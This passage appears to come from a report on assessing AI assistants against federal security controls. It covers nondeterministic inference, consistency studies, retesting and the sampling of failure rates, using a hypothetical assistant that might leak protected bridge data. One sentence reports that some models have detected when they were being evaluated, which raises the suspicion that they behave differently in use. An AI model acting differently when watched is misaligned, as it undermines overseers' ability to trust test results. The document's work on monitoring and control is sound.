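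Leaving the number open does little harm with laptops, where a bad setting usually shows up on many machines at once. With the assistant it can decide the finding. Suppose again that the assistant complies with a forbidden request one time in twenty, and that each trial is independent of the others. The chance that an assessor sees no failure at all in $n$ trials is

$$0.95^n$$

which is about 77% for five trials and 0.6% for a hundred. One assessor could run five trials and another a hundred, and each could say that the sample was sufficiently large. They would probably enter different findings for the same assistant.

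The second assessor must also decide whether the rule is "enforced" if the assistant broke it four times in a hundred. On a strict reading, a finding of "satisfied" allows no failures, so the agency would have to list the assistant in its plan of action and milestones, even though the assistant's developers may not know how to bring the failure rate to zero by any date. A more lenient reading requires a threshold, which the agency would have to invent.

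Defenders can rightly point out that the authorizing official may accept the risk under either finding, and that "four in a hundred" is more useful to the official than "satisfied" or "other than satisfied." But the official gets that figure only if the assessor chose to run the hundred trials.

### Flexible and consistent at once

NIST aims for consistency as well as flexibility. In the foreword to the 2014 revision, it calls consistency an important consideration and says that a major design objective was to give assessors a framework and a starting point for achieving it. With a firewall, the two aims rarely conflict, because agencies that tailor the procedure differently will still mostly find the same faults. With a language model, one agency may use five requests and another five hundred, and they may define a leak differently. If the first agency offers its finding to the second under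 reciprocity, the second will have to study the first's test methods before it can interpret the finding.

NIST's assessment cases, written by an interagency group led by the Justice Department, once partly remedied this. The group has since disbanded, and NIST does not plan to develop cases for the 2014 revision of SP 800-53A or later revisions, though it suggests that assessors use the old cases as models. An assessor who wants a worked example for a language model must therefore extrapolate from cases written for Revision 3 of the control catalog.

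The publication has never included detailed test scripts. NIST says that they may be necessary for a particular operating system or application, and treats them as more specific than its procedures. The same division of labor could work for language models if somebody wrote and shared the scripts. For now, an agency that makes full use of the flexibility has to design its own experiment, and few control assessors are trained to do that.

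### How the Defense Department applies the existing process

Version 2 of the *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (Department of Defense, 2025) illustrates the defenders' position in practice. It applies the department's normal risk management process to AI systems and explains how to tailor it. Most of the guide is advice, which the department's organizations can adjust to their missions. However, they cannot use tailoring to skip steps, and they must record in the security plan where they depart from the standard controls.

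DoD divides an AI system into two parts. One part, the *infrastructure layer*, is the servers or cloud service that host the model, and it needs an authorization to operate like any other system. DoD compares this layer to a "security wrapper" because it provides computing power and security monitoring around the model. The wrapper may also check the model's outputs, depending on how an agency builds it.

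The model does not need its own authorization. It goes through *Assess Only*, DoD's process for technology below the level of a complete system. A team works out which security requirements apply and assesses the model against them before use. The team then adds the evidence to the infrastructure's *authorization package*, the documents the official uses to make the decision.

For the bridge agency's assistant, the evidence that DoD asks for would be of uneven value:

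| Evidence | What it could show about the assistant |
|---|---|
| Software bill of materials, a list of the components in a piece of software | Whether the assistant depends on a library with a known flaw |
| Integrity checks on software and model | Whether the agency is running the approved copy of the model |
| Code review | Whether the mail tool checks a recipient's address before sending |
| Vulnerability scans | Whether the surrounding software has known weaknesses |
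| Results of testing the model | How often the assistant reveals protected information, if the testers measured that |

Only the last row concerns what the model does with a request. Its inclusion in the package supports the defenders' case, because an official who reads the test results can see a failure rate without any change to SP 800-53A. DoD also requires the team to retest the model after administrators fix a flaw in the infrastructure, in case the fix has affected how the model works.

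DoD does not settle how good the results must be. It says there is "currently no one-size-fits-all answer" to which cybersecurity criteria are sufficient, and advises teams to agree with the authorizing official on what each checkpoint must validate. It also expects that its AI office and the owners of individual systems will probably have to set thresholds for how well a model must work in operation. The official therefore gets more evidence than a finding alone provides, but has no common standard for judging it.

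DoD also separates security from performance. It leaves performance expectations for AI systems to a separate toolkit and says that authorizing officials are not responsible for model performance, although performance figures should inform their decisions. This works for a model that identifies vehicles in photographs, because how often it confuses a truck with a tank is a separate question from who can tamper with it. For the assistant, security and performance overlap, because the agency's flow policy requires keeping a bridge's weak point out of an email, and the model may do that well or badly. A team could record the leak rate as a performance figure and leave the AC-4 finding unchanged.

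The same difficulty arises when an agency replaces the model. According to DoD, adding a model to an approved system typically does not require a new authorization, though the official can decide otherwise and a change in risk should lead to one. The new model still needs its own assessment. The bridge agency would depend heavily on this assessment, because the new model has different weights and the earlier trials of refusals provide little evidence about how it will behave.

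### What NIST's AI overlays would change

NIST is adapting its controls to AI through *overlays*, published sets of adjustments to the catalog for one kind of system or use. In a January 2026 outline, NIST (2026) proposed five volumes: an overview and one each for predictive AI, generative AI, AI developers and AI agents. The outline has sample entries only for predictive AI, which estimates outcomes such as when a machine will break down or which job applicant will succeed. A language model that answers questions belongs in the generative volume, and an assistant that sends email probably also belongs in the agents volume.

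The outline gives some support to defenders of the existing procedures. NIST assumes throughout that an organization already has a process for assessing its controls, and does not propose to replace it. The proposed format for an entry covers the control's name, the stages of a model's life to which it applies, the assumptions behind it and the attacks it addresses. NIST can also adjust the control's wording, recommend values for the blanks that organizations fill in, and add to the control's explanatory text (the "discussion"), but the format has no field for an assessment procedure.

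A separate field might be unnecessary if NIST rewrote the controls themselves, since determination statements follow a control's content, but none of the eleven sample entries changes a control's wording. All eleven add to the discussion, and only the entry for RA-5, on vulnerability scanning, also fills in a blank in the control. It recommends scanning at deployment, after significant changes to the model and at intervals based on risk. An assessor could check that the scans followed that schedule. The determination statements for the other ten controls would stay the same.

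Some of the new discussion is still relevant to testing. For SC-7(10), which covers preventing data from leaving a system, NIST suggests that how often to test may depend on how sensitive the data is. For CM-4, which covers analyzing the impact of changes, NIST warns that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a model's behavior, which is a good reason to repeat tests after editing the system prompt.

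The entry for SA-15(1), quality metrics, comes closest to filling the gap left by the word "sample". NIST says there that an organization is not expected to deploy a model unless it meets metrics the organization has defined, which can include benchmarks for resistance to known attacks. An agency could set a maximum leak rate as one of these metrics, and its assessor could check that the model stayed below it. But NIST proposes no rate or number of trials, and an agency would have to add SA-15(1) because it is not in the moderate baseline.

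NIST's other candidates for the predictive overlay include SI-10(3), predictable behavior, and SA-17(3), formal correspondence. These are among the controls that fit a language model worst. They may be easier to apply to some predictive models, which take a fixed set of measurements and return a number or a category. Their inclusion suggests that NIST has not abandoned predictability as a requirement for AI systems, though the list is provisional and includes no wording for either control.

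The schedule has apparently slipped. NIST intended to publish drafts of the overview and the predictive volume by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, which ended in June, and to finish the whole series in 2027. In October 2026 it renamed the project because an executive order of September 29 had directed agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". In early December, the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still offered the January outline for download and listed no public draft of any volume.

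## Why the same test gives different results, and whether that can be removed

Both sides of the SP 800-53A argument accept that the bridge agency's assistant may refuse a request today and carry it out tomorrow. If engineers could prevent this, much of the argument would go away, because an assessor could test the assistant once and rely on the result, as with the mail gateway.

The same test can give different results for four reasons: the program chooses tokens at random, the server rounds its arithmetic differently from one run to the next, the input changes, or somebody changes the model or its instructions. Better engineering can remove the randomness and the rounding differences. It can't do much about the input, since staff will always ask for different things, and on a commercial service the vendor decides when the model changes.

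### Random choice of tokens

Sampling uses random numbers, which a computer usually gets from a formula. The formula produces the same series whenever it starts from the same number, called the *seed*, so using the same seed for each run should produce the same draws.

On a busy server this takes extra work, because the usual random function draws for many requests at once, and one user's draws can depend on who else is using the server. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a way around this for SGLang, a widely used open-source program for running language models. The server adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total:

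$$\text{next token} = \arg\max_i \left(\frac{z_i}{T} + g_i\right)$$

As before, $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature. The added noise $g_i$ follows the Gumbel distribution, which gives each token exactly the same chance of being chosen as an ordinary random draw would. The server computes the noise from the request's own seed, so other users' requests don't affect it.

In the earlier example, "No" has a score of 3, "Yes" has a score of 1 and the temperature is 1. If one seed gives "No" noise of 0.4 and "Yes" noise of 1.1, the totals are 3.4 and 2.1 and the model answers "No". About 12% of seeds give "Yes" the higher total. A given seed produces the same answer every time, provided the scores don't change.

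With the temperature at zero there is no draw to fix, but on most servers the scores themselves are not quite the same tomorrow.

### Rounding that depends on other people's requests

Computers store most fractional numbers to a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Real hardware keeps more digits, but each of a model's scores depends on a very large number of additions.

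Most language models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which split work among thousands of cores that finish in an unpredictable order. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that this unpredictable order is not the main cause of the variation, though many engineers had believed it was. The company's researchers multiplied the same two large tables of numbers on a GPU a thousand times and got exactly the same result every time.

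They traced the variation to how busy the server is. A server saves time by processing several users' requests together in a *batch*. Its *kernels*, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU, divide up their sums according to the size of the batch. When the batch is large, each core can work through a whole sum alone. Some cores would sit idle if the kernel did the same with a small batch, so it splits each sum among several cores and combines the parts at the end. The numbers in an engineer's request may therefore be added in a different order when the server is busy than when it is quiet. The server would return the same replies if it received exactly the same set of requests, but no user controls what everyone else sends.

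The resulting differences in score are tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost tied, but one different token can change the rest of the reply. Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times to Qwen3-235B, a large model whose weights are public, at a temperature of zero. It got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All thousand were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

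Nobody would call either version a failure, so the count of 80 probably overstates the problem for an assessor. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring what matters to an assessor. They gave two models 1,319 school mathematics problems at a temperature of zero and varied only the load on the server. The text of the reply changed on 790 problems for one model and 484 for the other, but the final answer changed on only 33 and 16, and overall accuracy hardly changed. An assessor who measured a rate over many requests would have got nearly the same figure at any load, while one who relied on a single problem had a 1% to 3% chance of picking one whose answer depended on the load.

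Rounding may matter more for an assistant that takes actions, because each of its choices affects the next. *Same Request, Different Answer* (Patodiya, 2026) tested the effect of *prefix caching* on eighty multi-step tasks in which a model used tools. With prefix caching, a server saves and reuses its intermediate results for text that many requests share, such as a system prompt. With the seed and settings fixed and requests handled one at a time, turning the cache on changed the model's series of actions in 36.2% of tasks. This rose to 75.0% when the model's weights were stored at lower precision to save memory. With the cache off, none of 800 repeated runs differed.

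Caching did not change overall accuracy in a companion test, so many of these detours were presumably harmless. But for the bridge agency, the steps an assistant takes can matter as much as its answer. An assistant that answers the engineer correctly may still have disclosed the weak point if it emailed the contractor for clarification first.

The same model, prompt and software also give different outputs on different GPUs, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026). *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number of GPUs affects the output too, and that the problem is worst for models that write out long reasoning before they answer, because an early difference has more text in which to grow.

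### What repeatable output costs

To fix the problem it had found, Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property it calls *batch invariance*. When it repeated the Feynman experiment, all thousand replies were identical.

The batch-invariant kernels were slower. On a smaller model, a server with one GPU took 26 seconds to produce a thousand short replies with its normal kernels and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. A better kernel for one part of the computation cut this to 42 seconds, still about 62% slower than normal. Later that month, LMSYS built the method into SGLang and reduced the average slowdown to about 34%.

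Newer methods add much less overhead. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant and that outputs vary because the server switches between kernels as the batch changes. Their system keeps constant the few values that control the switching. *BlockLock* (2026) describes another method, which leaves the kernels unchanged and keeps the layout of the batch constant.

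| Method | What stays fixed | Slowdown against normal operation |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025 | Order of addition inside each kernel | About 62% |
| LMSYS, September 2025 | The same, with faster kernels | About 34% on average |
| *BlockLock*, November 2026 | Layout of the batch | 5% to 7% |
| Xin and colleagues, November 2026 | Choice among fast kernels | 4% to 17% |

These figures come from different models, machines and workloads, so the ranking is rough. Xin and colleagues also timed the deterministic modes that come with SGLang and vLLM, another open-source server, and found them between 1.67 and 10.3 times slower than normal operation. An agency that switches on one of these built-in modes could see a much larger slowdown than the best results suggest.

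It could also try to limit the slowdown to the requests that need to be repeatable. In *LLM-42* (2026), Gond, Kamath and colleagues found that a single deterministic request in a batch of eleven cut the whole server's output by 56% under the usual method. They propose generating every reply at full speed, then rechecking only those that must be repeatable, using a fixed order of addition, and redoing any part that doesn't match. *CoRun* (2026), which pads every batch to a fixed shape, is faster when all requests have to be deterministic, but *LLM-42* does well when few do.

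If an agency wants the assessor's result to hold for the same request from an engineer, it has to run both requests the same way. Using a reproducible mode only for the assessor's tests would take little extra computation, since they are a tiny share of the agency's traffic, but the finding would then describe a mode that the staff never use. The engineer's request would still go through the fast path, where a near tie between two tokens could be resolved differently.

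The case for restoring determinism is strongest when an agency runs a model with public weights on its own servers. The agency can keep the seed, weights, software and hardware the same, and it will then get the same reply to the same input every time. The loss of speed may be modest. A second assessor could check the first one's result, and a penetration tester could replay an attack from the log.

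The agency could also detect changes by sending fifty fixed requests every night and comparing the replies with the approved ones, character by character. A mismatch would mean that somebody had altered the weights, the serving software, the settings or the machines. This resembles NIST's automated defect checks, except that it tests the running system instead of reading its settings, and it is probably the most useful thing determinism offers an assessor. The check would raise some false alarms, because Xin and colleagues' outputs match only within one deployment with one set of tuned values. If the agency bought newer GPUs, some replies might change for reasons unrelated to security.

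### What a hosted service offers

Many agencies will buy access to a vendor's model instead of running their own. They can often choose a dated version of the model and set the temperature, and some services also accept a seed. The vendor controls the kernels, batches, cache and GPUs.

trendig's *LLM-Testing*, which a German software testing consultancy last updated in October 2026, shows how far the customer's settings go. The consultancy called gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, nine hundred times with various settings. With the temperature at zero and a fixed seed, a hundred calls produced 30 different answers. This is one older model on one service, and others may do better. But any shared server that uses ordinary kernels has the same problem with load, and a seed doesn't touch it.

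Vendors could offer more. *Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, November 2026) describes batch-invariant kernels for Google's own AI chips. The kernels were built for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own outputs. This training can become unstable if the program that generates the outputs rounds differently from the one that learns from them. Developers therefore have their own reason to make deterministic inference efficient, but they may not offer it to customers. Gond and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that its use was largely confined to debugging and verification. An agency that needs deterministic inference from a vendor should probably ask for it in the contract, along with a dated model version, because outputs can still change if the vendor changes the weights.

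### Repeatable and still unpredictable

Suppose the bridge agency gets all of this and gives every distinct request its own fixed seed. The assistant used to comply with a forbidden request one time in twenty. Now it always gives the same response to the same request, so whether it fails depends on how the request is worded. If every wording used to carry the same 5% risk, about one wording in twenty now makes the assistant leak the report every time, and the rest never do. An assessor who tries one wording still has a 95% chance of seeing a refusal, and sending it another two hundred times would tell the assessor nothing new.

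The assessor's exact input will probably never occur again, because it includes that week's mail and search results. One extra email changes every score the model computes after it. These changes are usually too small to matter, but sometimes they determine whether the model attaches a report or declines to. Replacing a sentence with a bulleted list, or putting a long document between the agency's rule and the engineer's request, can have the same effect. None of these changes is intended to cause a failure. An attacker who searches for wording that causes one is a harder case.

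This is the difference between deterministic and predictable. Write $f(x)$ for what a mechanism does with input $x$. Determinism guarantees only that

$$x = x' \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = f(x')$$

which says nothing about an input the assessor hasn't tried. The gateway gives a much stronger guarantee. If $c(x)$ stands for the two conditions in its rule, the CUI marking and the approved list, then

$$c(x) = c(x') \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = f(x')$$

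One blocked message therefore represents every marked message to every unlisted address. Nobody can write down a $c$ for the assistant, so an assessor can be sure only about the input they tested.

Determinism helps more with retesting after a fix. Suppose a developer adds a firmer sentence to the system prompt, and a deterministic assistant then refuses a request it had previously carried out. The assessor can rule out chance and knows that the new sentence caused the refusal. But an added blank line might have had the same effect, by changing the scores just enough to reverse that one result. The assessor can find out whether the sentence did more than that only by trying other wordings of the request. These should include some that the assistant refused before the edit, because it may now carry them out.

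Language models are still far more predictable than a hash function, because developers train them to respond to what a request means, and most rewordings of a forbidden request get the same refusal. The formulas don't rule out a model that treats similar requests alike 99.99% of the time, but only measurement can show how close current models come to that.

### How consistent current models are

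The most relevant measurements come from Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which researchers sent to NIST in March about its draft guidance on testing language models. They had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as *agents*, systems that carry out tasks with tools, in more than 500 runs of standard test suites. They normally ran each task five times, and also varied the wording of the instructions, the format of the data and the faults in the surrounding software. They used twelve metrics to measure four properties: consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, the severity of failures, and predictability, by which they mean whether an agent can predict its own failures.

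The agents frequently produced different outcomes when they repeated a task under identical conditions. They often coped well with real faults, such as a service that timed out, but rewording a request without changing its meaning could make them fail or take different actions. An assessor would probably have expected the reverse, because testers of conventional software spend much of their effort on timeouts and malformed data and none on differences in a user's wording, such as "forward" versus "pass along".

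Most of the agents also couldn't distinguish the tasks they would get right from those they would get wrong. This makes it less useful to have the assistant ask a person for approval whenever it is unsure whether a message reveals too much, because it would often be confident when it was wrong.

The Princeton researchers also distinguish between systems that fail on the same requests every time and systems that fail on different ones, which matters a good deal for control assessment. Two assistants might each mishandle two of twenty test requests and so get the same score. If one always fails on the same two, say those involving scanned documents, the agency can block scanned documents and reasonably hope that this fixes the problem. If the other fails on a different two in every run, the agency has nothing to block. Deterministic inference would make the second assistant fail on the same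 two requests each time, but this would help little, because the two would have nothing in common that the agency could use to recognize the next request that will fail.

Between early 2024 and late 2025, the models' accuracy rose steadily while their overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers call these findings preliminary because they used a limited set of tests, and the newest models they tested are now about a year old. So the study is better evidence that accuracy can rise without a similar gain in reliability than it is of how reliable today's models are.

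*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study from Google, has 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a photograph that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, and the five best answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer consistently across repeated tries and across the variants in a family, the same five averaged 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five could solve every family on at least some tries, so their lower scores reflect inconsistency rather than a lack of ability.

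Part of this drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. The drop still matters to an agency, because its assistant will receive thousands of requests and must not leak the report in any of them.

There are better reasons not to apply the 86% directly to the bridge agency. Kelly and colleagues started each family from a question that at least one model had already got wrong, so the exam concentrates on models' weak spots. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and the agency's assistant works mostly with text, though inspection reports contain photographs. The exam also consists of single questions answered without tools. An assistant that reads mail, searches files and then writes a message can fail at more steps.

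Language models can be more consistent than people on some tasks. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compares the two on survey questions. When people saw an identical personality question twice, they gave the same answer about 73% of the time. The models ranged from 54% to 99%, and seven of them beat the human average. On another set of questions, people gave the same answer across rewordings about 85% of the time, while eight of the nine models did so every time. Answering a survey is very different from deciding what a contractor may know about a bridge, and consistency depends heavily on the task. That is a reason to test the assistant on the agency's own kind of requests instead of relying on a figure from a general exam.

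### Which changes call for a new test

Everything so far assumes that the model stays the same, but in practice the agency edits the system prompt, the vendor releases new models, and staff find new uses for the assistant. Three controls in NIST's catalog, all of them in every baseline, address most of these changes. CM-4 requires an organization to analyze the security impact of a change before making it. For moderate and high systems, the enhancement CM-4(2) also requires the organization to verify afterward that the affected controls still work. RA-5 requires vulnerability scans at intervals the organization chooses and whenever someone reports a new vulnerability that may affect the system. CA-7 requires a continuous monitoring strategy, in which the organization decides what to measure and how often to reassess its controls.

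None of the three was written with language models in mind, so an agency has to work out for itself which events count. For the assistant, a reasonable division would be:

| Event | Can the agency see it? | Control | What to test again |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency rewords the system prompt | Yes | CM-4 | All the behavior tests, including those that passed |
| The agency adds a tool or another mailbox | Yes | CM-4 | The same tests, plus new ones that use the addition |
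| The vendor replaces the model | Yes, if the agency uses a dated version | CM-4 | Every finding that depends on the model's behavior |
| The vendor changes its serving software or hardware | Usually not | CA-7 | A fixed set of requests, on a schedule |
| Someone publishes a new way to attack such models | Yes | RA-5 | The assistant's response to that attack |
| Staff start using the assistant for other work | Only from its logs | CA-7 | New test cases, which the assessor draws from recent use |

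The system prompt is the only place where the agency has told the assistant its rule about CUI, and any edit to it changes the input to every later request. The full set of tests should therefore run again after each edit, which is practical only if the agency has automated it. In most organizations, editing the prompt doesn't feel like changing a security mechanism, so a developer may do it casually, for example to make the assistant apologize less.

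A new model needs its own assessment, and the Defense Department's process reflects this. The assessment is necessary even if the model scores higher on general tests, since the Princeton researchers found that a more accurate model can be less consistent than its predecessor. Findings from the previous model's assessment can still help the assessor choose which requests to try.

For *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on 87 papers and three workshops with federal agencies and outside experts. They say that testing before release can't be enough, partly because AI outputs typically vary under the same input conditions and partly because real use is more varied than laboratory conditions. They add that some models have detected when someone was evaluating them, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently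 in use. An agency should therefore check the assistant's real outgoing mail as well as its responses to test requests.

Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories, among them functionality, security and compliance. Repeating a control test falls mainly under compliance, which includes adherence to standards and controls and was one of the areas that both the workshops and the literature covered least. Their publication, AI 800-4, mostly records problems and doesn't set requirements. Participants complained that they lacked trusted standards for monitoring, that they couldn't see enough of how a vendor's model worked, and that vendors released new features faster than customers could check them against policy. AI 800-4 lists when and how often to monitor as an open question, so it doesn't give agencies a frequency to write into their CA-7 strategies.

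### How long a finding on a hosted model lasts

How long a finding stands depends mostly on what the agency has bought. If its contract names a dated model version, and the agency controls the system prompt and the tools, a finding can reasonably stand until one of those changes or someone publishes a relevant attack. The vendor may still alter its servers. Xin and colleagues' results suggest that this would change a lot of wording but only a small share of decisions, and the agency could check for such changes with a short set of scheduled tests. Because a hosted model's replies vary anyway, the agency would have to compare monthly failure rates rather than look for exact matches.

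Some services also offer a general name that always points to the vendor's latest model. A finding then describes the model that answered on the day of the test. If the agency tests every three months and the vendor switches models the day after a test, the authorization could rest on evidence about a different model until the next test, without anyone at the agency noticing. For a control that depends on the model's behavior, an authorizing official would have good grounds to refuse this arrangement outright.

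Vendors eventually retire even dated versions of their models. The agency has until the announced retirement date to test the replacement, rewrite any part of the system prompt that no longer works, and get the official's decision. If it starts too late, it must either switch off an assistant its engineers rely on or run the new model based on findings from testing the old one.

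## Measuring a failure rate in place of a single pass or fail

Even if the assistant always gave the same answer to the same request, the bridge agency's assessor would learn little about requests that nobody has tried. One proposed remedy is to estimate how often the assistant breaks the rule instead of giving it a single pass or fail. The assessor runs many trials, counts the failures and calculates how high the true failure rate could plausibly be. Manufacturers have judged batches of parts this way for about a century.

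### A determination statement with a number in it

The AC-4 statement on traffic between connected systems requires the system to enforce approved authorizations, with no mention of how often. For the assistant, the agency could restate it like this:

*When a member of staff asks the assistant to write to an outside recipient and the task draws on marked documents, the assistant discloses CUI in fewer than 1% of cases, with 95% confidence.*

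To use this statement, the agency has to decide which requests count as cases of this kind, what counts as a disclosure, what rate it will tolerate and how sure it wants to be. SP 800-53A allows these choices because assessors may tailor a procedure or write a new one.

Before testing, the assessor draws test cases from the kind of work the statement covers, writes down what counts as a disclosure, and sets the number of trials and the maximum number of failures allowed for a pass. Each trial runs in a fresh session so one reply can't influence the next. Someone then reads every message the assistant tried to send and counts the disclosures. The finding is still "satisfied" or "other than satisfied", but the authorizing official can see what the assistant had to do to pass.

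### How many clean trials a bound takes

Suppose the assistant fails at a true rate $p$ and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. If that chance is below 5% for some value of $p$, a clean record is good evidence that the true rate is lower. The 95% upper bound is the value at which the chance is exactly 5%:

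$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3.

| Trials, all without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |
| 2,995 | Just under 0.1% |

The top row shows the single refusal that earned the assistant a "satisfied" earlier. That refusal is good evidence only against a failure rate above 95%. The assessor needs 299 trials without a failure to support the restated statement.

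"95% confidence" means that an assistant with a true failure rate of 1% or more has less than a 5% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. This doesn't mean that an assistant that passed has a 95% chance of having a failure rate below 1%, because that chance also depends on the mix of assistants the agency tests. Suppose that of every hundred assistants vendors submit, ninety fail at a rate of 1% and ten never fail. About four or five of the ninety will pass by luck, along with all ten of the others, so nearly a third of the assistants that pass will have a 1% failure rate.

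### Passing a bad assistant and failing a good one

The 299-trial plan can easily reject an assistant that meets the requirement. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.2%, one-fifth of the agency's limit, still has a 45% chance of at least one failure in 299 trials. Its developer would then have to look for a fault in a system that already meets the requirement, and staff would have to work without it in the meantime.

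The agency can reduce this risk by allowing a failure or two, but it must then run more trials to keep the same protection against a bad assistant:

| Trials | Failures allowed | Chance that an assistant with a 1% rate passes | Chance that an assistant with a 0.2% rate fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5% | 45% |
| 473 | 1 | 5% | 24% |
| 628 | 2 | 5% | 13% |
| 773 | 3 | 5% | 7% |

Quality engineers call the chance of passing a bad product the *consumer's risk* and the chance of rejecting a good one the *producer's risk*. For a fixed number of trials, lowering one raises the other. An assessor who ran 299 trials and allowed one failure would reject the better assistant only about 12% of the time but pass the one with a 1% failure rate about 20% of the time.

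The assessor has to choose a row before starting. Starting with 299 trials and extending to 473 after a single failure, to use the second row, gives the assistant two chances to pass. An assistant with a 1% failure rate would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

Retesting after a fix gives a faulty assistant more chances to pass by luck. Suppose the assistant fails at a rate of 1%, and its developer rewords the system prompt and repeats the 299 trials up to five times, stopping at the first pass. If the rewording never changes the failure rate, the assistant has about a 22% chance of passing. The report should therefore list every attempt, and the official should be suspicious of a pass on the fifth.

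### Why ten runs of one request are not ten requests

Rerunning a request takes almost no effort, while writing a realistic new one might take an engineer half an hour, so an assessor who needs 300 trials will be tempted to write 30 scenarios and run each one ten times.

This would work if the runs were independent, but the assistant's chance of failing varies from scenario to scenario. If it handles a scenario well nine times, it will probably do so the tenth time too, so the tenth run adds little. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, $\rho$. It is 0 if one run of a scenario says nothing about the next run of it, and 1 if all runs of a scenario come out alike. With $m$ runs per scenario, the *design effect* gives the factor by which repetition inflates the apparent amount of evidence:

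$$1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 9 \times 0.5 = 5.5$$

At a correlation of 0.5, the 300 runs are equivalent to about 55 independent trials. If all 300 pass, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 5.3%, not 1%.

Running each scenario more times adds little information, and none if the setup is fully deterministic. With 30 scenarios and the same correlation, a million runs of each would be equivalent to no more than 60 independent trials. To match 299 independent trials, the assessor could write 299 scenarios and run each once, or write 165 and run each ten times.

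The assessor also needs a value for $\rho$. If the assistant never fails, the results can't show whether its failures cluster, so the value has to come from a pilot or from an earlier version that did fail. The assessor can avoid assuming a correlation by counting each scenario as one trial, which the assistant fails if any of the ten runs leaks. Thirty clean scenarios then give an upper bound of about 9.5% on the share of scenarios that produce a leak within ten runs, which is high given that the test took 300 runs.

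Repeats are still useful for finding out whether the assistant fails on the same scenarios each time or on different ones.

### A grader that makes mistakes

Reading hundreds of messages takes time, so many assessors will want a second language model to grade them. Suppose the grader catches 90% of real disclosures and also wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages. If $q$ is the share of messages it flags, the estimated true failure rate is

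$$p = \frac{q - 0.02}{0.90 - 0.02}$$

If the grader flags 29 messages out of 1,000, the estimated leak rate is 0.009 / 0.88, or about 1%. That means the assistant leaked about ten times, and the grader caught nine of those leaks and raised about twenty false alarms. The uncorrected rate of 2.9% is nearly three times too high.

False alarms also make a plan that allows no failures unworkable. With this grader, an assistant that never leaked anything would get through 299 trials without a flag only about 0.2% of the time. Having a person read each flagged message solves this and takes little time, since there are only a few dozen. Researchers at Princeton University had a language model check records of agents' work against a list of rules and quote the evidence for each violation. Doing the same here would speed up the reading.

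Missed leaks are harder to deal with because nobody sees them. If the grader catches 90% of leaks, the assessor needs 332 trials without a confirmed leak to support a bound of 1%, instead of 299. The 90% is also an estimate. If the grader caught 45 of 50 known leaks in a check, its true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 80%, and a cautious assessor would plan for 373 trials.

*Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), recommends checking automated scores against human judgments on a representative set of outputs. When failures are rare, such a set contains far too few of them to show how many the automated grader misses. At a leak rate of 1%, 200 representative messages would contain about two leaks. The agency would have to write several dozen leaking messages, some of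 them subtle, and mix them in with the real ones.

Grading errors can distort measures of reliability more than measures of accuracy. When the Princeton researchers removed tasks with known grading errors from a customer service test, nearly all the agents scored better at predicting their own failures, because some of their apparent overconfidence had come from wrong answer keys.

### What NIST has published on the statistics

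NIST has begun to write about these problems, though for AI testing in general. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in February as AI 800-3, separates two quantities that testers often confuse. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on a fixed set of questions, and *generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on all the questions that set represents.

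For the bridge agency, the equivalents are the leak rate on the assessor's 30 scenarios and the leak rate on all requests like them. Running the 30 scenarios thousands of times would measure the first rate almost exactly but leave the second uncertain. The assessor needs the second rate for a security finding, because the staff will never send the assessor's own requests.

Keller and colleagues recommend a family of methods called *generalized linear mixed models*. Adapted to the assistant, a simple one looks like this:

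$$\ln\frac{p_j}{1-p_j} = \mu + u_j$$

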